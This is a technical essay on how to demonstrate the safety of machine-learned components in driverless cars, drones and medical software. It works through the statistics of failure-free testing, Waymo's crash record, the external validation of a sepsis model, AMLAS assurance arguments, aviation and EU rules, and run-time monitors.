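Both papers also reject reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the faults that testers have found and corrected. In one program that Butler and Finelli examine, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would need 23 corrections, and the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults which cause frequent failures show up first, so later ones take longer to find and correcting them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A correction can also introduce a new fault, which is a particular worry when the correction means retraining a learned component.

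Adding a second system helps less than it would if the two failed independently, because both tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Suppose two detectors each miss 2% of aircraft. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.04% of aircraft. If all the misses fall in the hardest tenth of the images, where each detector misses 20% independently of the other, both miss 0.4%, ten times as many.

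### The 275 million miles

Driverless cars have a more modest benchmark, the human driver. US traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, used the formula for tests without failures to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher:

n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

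A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. The same reasoning gives very different distances for other claims:

| Claim at 95% confidence | Result on the road | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Injury rate no higher than 77 per 100 million miles | No injuries | 3.9 million |
| Fatality rate no higher than that of human drivers | No deaths | 275 million |
| Fatality rate no higher than that of human drivers | One death | 435 million |
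| Fatality rate below that of human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | About 43 deaths | 5 billion |
| Fatality rate known to within 20% | About 96 deaths | 8.8 billion |

For the claim of 5 billion miles, let H be the human rate and λ the car's true rate. Chance makes the observed rate vary by about √(λ/n), and the difference H − λ has to be 1.645 times as large as this for 95% confidence:

n = λ · (1.645 / (H − λ))²

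Even after 5 billion miles, the cars would have only about an even chance of passing, because the observed rate is as likely to be above the true rate as below it.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises such estimates by RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This criticism does not apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which was calculated without the normal distribution. A more serious limitation is that all these figures assume a constant failure rate, although the software and the roads change while the cars are driving those miles.

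### Conservative Bayesian inference

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses nothing about the car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by one of the researchers who later revisited the problem, objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions first. The researchers therefore calculate how much the driving increases developers' existing confidence.

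Ordinary Bayesian inference would require a probability for every possible failure rate, which engineers can rarely justify. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two statements and assumes the least favourable probabilities that agree with them. Suppose tests, proofs and simulations make the engineers confident, with probability θ, that the fatality rate is at most ε. They want to show that it is at most p, which is larger than ε. In the worst case, the rate is exactly ε if they are right and only just above p if they are wrong, because a rate just above the limit is the hardest to rule out. After n miles without a death, their confidence that the rate is at most p is:

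θ · e^(−εn) / (θ · e^(−εn) + (1 − θ) · e^(−pn))

Setting this equal to the required confidence c and solving for n gives:

n = ln(c · (1 − θ) / ((1 − c) · θ)) / (p − ε)

If p is the human fatality rate and ε a tenth of it, reaching 95% confidence takes:

| Confidence before driving (θ) | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 94% | 20 million |

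Strong prior evidence therefore saves most of the miles, while weak prior evidence saves none.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) studies how to reason cautiously from an expert's stated confidence. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that an emergency system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses. In the worst case, the system fails at exactly that rate if the expert is right and every time if the expert is wrong. The overall chance of failure is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1.1%, which is 11 times the expert's figure. A short period of failure-free use greatly reduces this chance, because a system that always fails would do so on its first use. After 100 uses without a failure, the worst case falls to about 0.104%.

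Operating experience justifies even more confidence if there is good reason to believe that a system has no faults at all. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* studies this case. If engineers are 90% sure that a system has no faults, any failure-free period gives at least a 93% chance of another failure-free period ten times as long. An observer with no prior evidence would put that chance at 9%. Believing that a system has no faults may be defensible for a small collision-avoidance network with a proof over its whole input range, but not for an image detector that already misses 2% of aircraft in tests.

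The result depends heavily on the prior confidence, which developers have an interest in overstating. Littlewood and Strigini show how little confidence a good track record justifies. If a company's last ten products all met their targets, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will meet its target is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%.

### Waymo's record on city streets

The largest body of evidence from a learned system in service comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. By Waymo's own analysis, they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The figures imply about 183 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and about three with serious injuries or deaths instead of 58.

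Chance hardly matters with so many crashes. If the human benchmark is right, the 95% range for the reduction in injury crashes is roughly 79% to 85%. Calculating the benchmark is harder. Waymo counts crashes that it has to report to the federal government and compares them with police records from the same areas, excluding freeways. It makes three main adjustments:

- It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100.
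- It weights human crash rates by where its own cars drive, because dense districts have more crashes.
- It raises the number of human injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police. Without this step, the reduction would be about 74%.

| Area | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
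| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's own rate is similar everywhere, so the reduction varies mostly because the benchmark does.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, checked the record independently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving driverless cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles to the end of 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer with injuries. Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice, while other vehicles ran into the back of its cars 13 times.

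The studies agree on the overall figure but differ widely on the benchmark for human drivers. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of the benchmark Waymo uses. They averaged over the whole urban area and did not correct for unreported crashes. That correction accounts for a factor of only about 1.5, so most of the difference probably comes from the choice of streets. Even against the lower benchmark, Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes in the city.

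Some of Waymo's safety advantage comes from its cars often being empty. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. But Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which any airbag opened, and its airbags open whether or not anyone is on board. Teoh and colleagues point out that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not make a car safe. Perez's *What experts say about LA’s autonomous cars and their safety record* (2026) likewise describes an improving record with caveats. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls for better federal monitoring. Other companies publish little or no mileage data, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them.

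Waymo's mileage is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but this does not establish how its fatality rate compares with that of human drivers. Their figure assumes no deaths over that distance, and it uses a national fatality rate that includes freeways and country roads. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatalities.

### Freeway closures and recalls

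In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that several cars had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

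The good record and the failures are compatible. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so it contains no evidence about freeway closures. Even if it included freeways, a count of injury crashes would not include a car that drives into a closure and hurts nobody. If a fleet met one closure per million miles, entered it every time, and injured someone in 1% of these cases, its injury rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles.

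Operation revealed the problem, which may not have been on any list of test scenarios. Developers can use such incidents to extend the ODD description, add test cases and search for related failures. To support a claim about closures, they would have to count closures instead of miles. A hundred consecutive closures handled correctly would still allow a failure rate of up to 3%.

### A sepsis model at a new hospital

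Epic, a maker of hospital software, supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many used it before outsiders had examined it closely. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. External validation means testing a model on data from a place that played no part in its development.

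They examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it 63% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and Epic's own documents reported 76% to 83%. At the alert threshold they studied, the results were:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
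| Stays with an alert | 18% |
| Sepsis cases with an alert | 33% |
| Alerts that were correct | 12% |
| Sepsis cases with an alert where doctors had not given antibiotics in time | 7% |

Staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis, and the model would still have missed two thirds of the cases. Widespread use had not exposed this miss rate, because a missed case looks the same as one that doctors found by themselves. Measuring it requires a study that compares every alert with every diagnosis.

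A later study at the same university (Kamran et al., 2024) suggests why the model could look better than it was. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time based on its scores from the entire stay, 62% based on scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% based on scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture. It seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, a form of leakage that makes a warning less useful.

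The drop at a new site is common, though often smaller. In 2022, Yu and colleagues reviewed 86 externally validated algorithms that diagnose from medical images. Performance fell for 81% of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the fall was at least 0.05 for about half of the 86 and at least 0.10 for about a quarter. Many authorised products have even less public evidence. In 2024, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 AI devices that the US regulator had authorised.

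### How evidence ages

A model's operating conditions change at once when it moves to another hospital, but they can also change at a single site, either gradually or suddenly after an outside event. When the first COVID-19 patients arrived in early 2020, the share of patients for whom Epic's model raised a sepsis alert rose from 9% to 21% across 24 hospitals within a few weeks. The model had not changed, but many patients now had fever and breathing problems from a disease absent from its training data. A drone detector could face a similar problem if a new type of drone became common after it was trained.

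Developers can watch for drift without labels by comparing current inputs, outputs and alert rates with those from the validation period. If these have changed, the old evidence may no longer apply, but developers need fresh labels to determine whether the model has become worse. In medicine, the outcome may take months to become clear. Performance can also worsen while the alert rate stays the same, because new misses and new false alarms can cancel out.

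Updates cause a different problem, because a crash rate measured on one software version may not hold for the next. Waymo pools all its releases to have enough data, and points out that researchers commonly do the same for other safety technology. Pooling can hide a bad release. Suppose a new version doubles the injury crash rate from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles and drives 10 million of the 271 million miles. The pooled rate rises only to about 0.70. An analyst who looked at the new version separately would probably notice the change, because it would have about 13 injury crashes instead of seven, and a count that high would occur by chance only 2% of the time. But serious crashes occur only about once per 100 million miles, so even a separate analysis would not reveal a doubling of their rate.

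Discarding all earlier experience after each update would be too strict, since most of the vehicle and much of its behaviour may stay the same. Conservative Bayesian inference lets developers give that experience partial weight. Suppose they are 95% confident that the old version's fatality rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, and 90% confident that the new version is no worse than the old. In the worst case, the 5% and 10% doubts add up, leaving 85% confidence that the new version's rate is also at most a tenth of the human rate. By the formula above, the developers would then need about 123 million miles without a death to be 95% confident of the much weaker claim that the new version is no worse than human drivers. At five million miles a week, that would take almost half a year, and many developers update their software more often.

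Developers can gain some evidence sooner by running the new version in shadow mode, where it processes live sensor data while the old version stays in control. They can then examine every case where the new version would have acted differently. Shadow mode works well for a detector, whose output can be compared image by image. For a driving system, it has the same weakness as a replayed recording, because developers can't observe what would have happened if the new version had been in control.

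## How approval processes combine the evidence

No single kind of evidence covers all four requirements, so an applicant has to show how test scores, proofs, simulations and service records together support one conclusion. An assurance argument does this. Its top claim is that the component is safe enough for its intended use, and each claim below it rests on narrower claims or directly on evidence.

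### The AMLAS method

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build such an argument. The method, developed at the University of York, has six stages: scope, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. In each stage, developers produce evidence and fill in a template for one part of the argument. If verification reveals a problem, they go back and may have to change the data or even the requirements.

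Engineers first work out how a wrong output could contribute to a hazard of the whole system. From this they derive a requirement in everyday terms, then translate it into something measurable. In one example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians "in their correct position", which is translated into a maximum error of five pixels for the model. On a camera 2,000 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, five pixels correspond to about 13 centimetres at 50 metres, but to about 10 metres at four kilometres. A pixel limit that suits a pedestrian detector may therefore allow a quite different position error in an aircraft detector.

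Another example requires the component to identify anyone present "with an accuracy of at least 0.93". If few frames contain a person, a component that never reports anyone could meet this threshold. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure. To validate the translated requirements, they suggest expert review, or simulating a system whose component meets the requirements and checking whether the system is safe.

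### An argument for the aircraft detector

For the camera-based detector, the hazard is a collision with an aircraft that the drone's pilot did not know about. Suppose the pilot needs a warning when the aircraft is four kilometres away, which leaves 40 seconds at a closing speed of 100 metres per second. Engineers might then require the detector to find the aircraft in at least 97% of images taken at that range. The argument could look like this:

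| Claim | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| A warning at four kilometres prevents a collision | Safety assessment of the whole system | AMLAS treats this as an assumption |
| Finding the aircraft in 97% of images gives a warning in time | Expert review, simulation | Misses may cluster in one encounter |
| The datasets cover the ODD in the right proportions | Counts of conditions, goodness-of-fit tests, label checks | Conditions missing from the list, such as smoke |
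| The learning process is sound | Development records, repeated training | Models from one process can behave differently |
| The model finds 97% of aircraft in new images | Test set hidden from the developers | Holds only for conditions like those sampled |
| It copes with sensor noise, haze and low sun | Altered images, worst-case searches, local proofs | Artificial haze may be unrealistic, and proofs cover tiny regions |
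| The inference model works equally well on the drone | Tests on the target hardware, simulated encounters, test flights | Realism of the simulated images, assumed frequencies |
| The system remains safe in service | Monitors, backups, operating records | Unnoticed misses |

The argument can be no stronger than its weakest claim, and doubts about different claims add up. When the developers are 95% sure of each of the eight claims, the chance that all of them are true is about 66% if the doubts are independent, and could be as low as 60% if they are not.

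AMLAS requires at least one verification activity for each requirement, which can be testing, formal proof or both. It gives no method for supporting the claims that the test platform represents the one used in operation and that the mathematical model in a proof represents the real network. Hawkins and colleagues also list neuron coverage from DeepXplore as possible evidence, but it should carry little weight because later studies found little connection between coverage and faults.

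Reviewers can strengthen an argument by looking for reasons a claim might be false, known as defeaters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes templates for recording them. A defeater for the detector's test score might be that some test images came from the same flights as the training images. The applicant then has to either refute the defeater, for instance with a record of how the images were divided, or weaken the claim.

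### Empirical, statistical and formal methods

To choose evidence for each claim, an applicant can use the comparison of statistical, formal and empirical methods that Galibert and colleagues made for MLEAP. Statistical methods calculate measures on test data. Formal methods provide the proofs and bounds discussed earlier. Empirical methods rely partly on human judgement and include field trials, benchmarks and expert assessment of outputs.

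| Property | Empirical | Statistical | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the learning algorithm | Not suitable | Suitable | Not suitable |
| Stability of the trained or inference model | Possible, with limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| Bias and variance | Poorly suited | Suitable | Poorly suited |
| Robustness in corner cases | Only for very specific catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | With statistical methods |
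| Relevance: which parts of an input determine the output | Expert judgement | Not suitable | With empirical methods |
| Reachability: which states the system can get into over time | Not suitable | Not suitable | Suitable |

Galibert and colleagues recommend combining the methods because each covers something the others leave out. Sampling works for large models but tests only a tiny share of possible images. A proof covers every input in a region, but the region is usually small. A field trial tests the whole system in real surroundings, but gives little insight into the model and less confidence in the result. For the detector, this might mean combining a large random test, proofs around difficult images and a series of test flights.

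The table records judgements made in advance, not measurements of how many faults each method finds. It also doesn't quite match the accompanying text, which rates empirical methods as moderately suitable for every property.

### Agreement on a shared dataset

Several methods can agree and still be wrong if they use the same data. Suppose an aircraft detector's dataset has no images of white aircraft in haze. The test score does not cover this case, the noise tests only alter images from the same dataset, and the local proofs only cover regions around those images. All three results can be good even if the detector misses every white aircraft in haze.

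A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a detector is equally likely to be acceptable or unacceptable, and an acceptable one passes every check. If it is unacceptable, there is a 10% chance that the dataset lacks the condition in which it fails, so every method passes it. Otherwise, each method independently has a 20% chance of passing it. The probability that k methods all pass an unacceptable detector is:

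0.1 + 0.9 · 0.2ᵏ

After one successful check, the detector has a 78% probability of being acceptable. Three successful checks on the same dataset raise this to 90%, but further checks on that dataset cannot raise it above 91%. Three successful checks on separately collected datasets, with independent gaps, would raise it to 98%.

Hawkins and colleagues want verification data that the developers never see. For more critical components, they also want separate teams or organisations. Even then, if both teams collect images from the same list of conditions, a condition missing from the list will probably be missing from both datasets.

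### The rules in December 2026

EASA published its first formal proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. The proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and contains detailed specifications for systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that responses to those comments were still pending in September.

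A second proposal would apply this general framework to individual areas of aviation. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned it for 2026, but it was still pending in September. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 sets of rules to amend, from airworthiness to ground handling.

Comments to EASA on Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper were due by 12 August 2026. EASA can make its concept papers binding for particular projects. It did this in April 2022 with *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*, a special condition under the rules for small aeroplanes. The condition required applicants to demonstrate compliance with every applicable objective of the first Concept Paper.

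The aviation industry is drafting a joint standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European working group's page, gives a target date of 31 December 2026. The previous target was June. A first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The first issue will cover only supervised learning that ends before the component enters service.

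ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles in 2024. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) describes it as an assurance specification for AI in cars. It supplements existing vehicle safety standards and, like AMLAS, links safety requirements, data and test results in an assurance argument.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. According to the Council of the EU, most high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft, but the EU has to take its requirements into account when it makes aviation rules.

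| Document | Main evidence | Numerical limits for the component |
|---|---|---|
| NPA 2025-07 | Risk assessment, learning assurance, monitoring in service | The organisation defines its own performance indicators |
| Concept Paper | Objectives for data, learning, verification and human oversight | None in Issue 2, on which Proposed Issue 03 builds |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 (draft) | Process objectives, performance requirements | Derived from the system's requirements |
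| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements, data, tests, assurance argument | The manufacturer sets and justifies them |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Declared accuracy, measures against errors and attacks | None |

Some of these rules contain numerical limits, but these apply to hazards. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an unofficial blog post, NPA 2025-07 defines "extremely improbable" as less than once in a billion operating hours. An applicant still has to work out what miss rate the detector can have under that limit. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) argues that general standards cannot fix thresholds for individual fields. This is reasonable, since a 2% miss rate may be harmless in one system and deadly in another. Without fixed thresholds, two manufacturers may justify different limits for the same detector, and the authority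 has to judge both arguments.

### Lower criticality and conventional backups

Designers can make approval easier by relying less on the component. Aviation grades equipment by the effect of a failure, from level A for catastrophic effects down to level E for none. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept no learned components at levels A or B, and the first issue of ED-324 has the same limit.

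The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began with a level D function in which a small network from Collins Aerospace suggests a cruising altitude and the pilot decides whether to use it. Collins described the network's design and ODD, its training data and process, and its test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy existing rules. The network received no concessions for being a small part of a larger system.

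A conventional backup lowers the reliability required of the component. Suppose a drone meets an aircraft on a collision course once every 1,000 flight hours, every undetected aircraft leads to a collision, and the safety assessment allows one collision per million hours. On its own, the detector can miss at most one in 1,000 of these aircraft. If the drone also has a radio receiver that picks up 99% of aircraft from their transponder signals, the detector can miss one in ten. By the formula for tests without failures, the developers then need 29 successful test encounters instead of about 3,000.

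This works only if the receiver and the detector fail on different aircraft. If the 1% without a working transponder are mostly white gliders, and the detector misses half of them, the drone will have five collisions per million hours. To check this, developers have to test the detector specifically on aircraft the receiver cannot pick up.

The lookup tables that collision-avoidance networks imitate can serve as a backup, but networks that process camera images have no such table. In 2021, Damour and colleagues proposed a hybrid version of ACAS Xu that saves memory by using networks where their advice is provably consistent with the tables and keeping the original tables elsewhere.

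### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A run-time monitor checks whether the component is still operating in suitable conditions. The simplest monitors measure a known condition. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car whose pedestrian detector needs daylight measures the light level and hands control to the driver when it gets too dark. Engineers can verify such a monitor like any other equipment, but it cannot detect a condition it doesn't measure.

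Other software can correct the component's occasional mistakes. Hawkins and colleagues describe a detector that must be 80% accurate in each frame and takes a majority vote over several frames. With five frames and independent errors, the vote is right 94% of the time. If the errors come from a pedestrian in dark clothing who is hard to see in every frame, voting helps very little. For its traffic detector, Daedalean and EASA's *CoDANN II* considers conventional tracking software alongside monitors for unfamiliar inputs.

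Monitors for unfamiliar inputs are harder to build. One method uses the network's confidence, but Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern networks are often overconfident. Another method estimates how probable an image is, given the training data. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues trained such estimators on photographs of animals and vehicles, and found that the estimators assigned higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of image they had been trained on.

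OpenOOD v1.5, a 2023 benchmark, compared many monitors on a standard ImageNet classifier. The best monitor that needed no retraining ranked a very different image, such as a close-up of a texture, as less familiar than an ordinary one about 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure fell to about 78% for unfamiliar objects that resembled the known classes. This harder task is closer to what a detector encounters in the sky, though newer monitors may do better.

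Even a good monitor can produce too many false alarms. Suppose one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 95% of unfamiliar images and 5% of ordinary ones. About 98% of its alerts are then false. At 30 images per second, it raises roughly 90 false alerts a minute. Designers can require several alerts in a row before issuing a warning, but this delays warnings and may suppress real ones.

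An unfamiliar image is also an imperfect sign that the detector is wrong. A white aircraft in haze may resemble empty sky so closely that the detector misses it and the monitor raises no alarm. Conversely, the detector may work well above an unfamiliar landscape.

The monitor needs verification too. As with a discriminator for datasets, its developers can test it only on unfamiliar images that they have thought to collect. AMLAS includes the claim that monitoring will identify any erroneous behaviour that could violate a safety requirement. To catch every missed aircraft, the monitor would have to detect those aircraft itself, which would make it a better detector than the one it monitors. In practice, an applicant can make the claim only for a list of known failures. AMLAS also requires evidence that the system responds safely to an alert, for example by slowing down or switching to the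 backup in time.

### Human oversight

A pilot or driver may serve as the final backup, but EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. People need suitable information, training and time to intervene. They may also trust the system too much. If a detector finds 98 of every 100 aircraft, the pilot will rarely have to find one without help and may gradually stop looking.

Pilot oversight works better for false alarms than for misses. When the detector reports an aircraft, the pilot can look in that direction and check, but nothing prompts the pilot to look for an aircraft the detector has missed. An applicant who relies on the pilot to find missed aircraft therefore needs tests with real pilots, ideally after hours of uneventful flight.

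According to mefby.vercel.app, Proposed Issue 03 allows a separate "operational oversight system" to monitor systems with less human involvement in place of a person. This oversight system raises the same verification questions as any other monitor.

### Process evidence and measured behaviour

Much of EASA's learning assurance covers how developers made the component. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that ED-324 emphasises development processes over evaluation of the deployed model. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for the model's characteristics, such as its expected error, the confidence in that estimate and its sensitivity to input changes, and then to show that the deployed system meets them.

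Aviation already relies on process evidence for conventional software, because no feasible amount of testing can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours. Process evidence can also reveal errors that don't show up in a test score, such as leakage between the training and test sets.

However, the same process can produce different models, as D'Amour and colleagues found with their 50 image classifiers. The process evidence would be the same for all of them, so an applicant could not use it to choose which one to install. People also cannot check a network's weights against the requirements the way they check conventional code.

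SAE International and EUROCAE state that a deployed model is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. This distinction is difficult to apply to a detector that meets its requirements and still misses 2% of aircraft. The applicant has to measure such a component's behaviour and show that the rest of the system can tolerate its errors.

Process evidence therefore cannot replace measurements, although it is needed to make them credible. The two authorities differ less in practice than their positions suggest. EASA also requires tests of the inference model, and the evidence Collins gave the FAA included a description of the training process. Their disagreement is harder to resolve for failures too rare to measure. The documented process may make these failures less likely, but approved learned components have too little service experience to show by how much.
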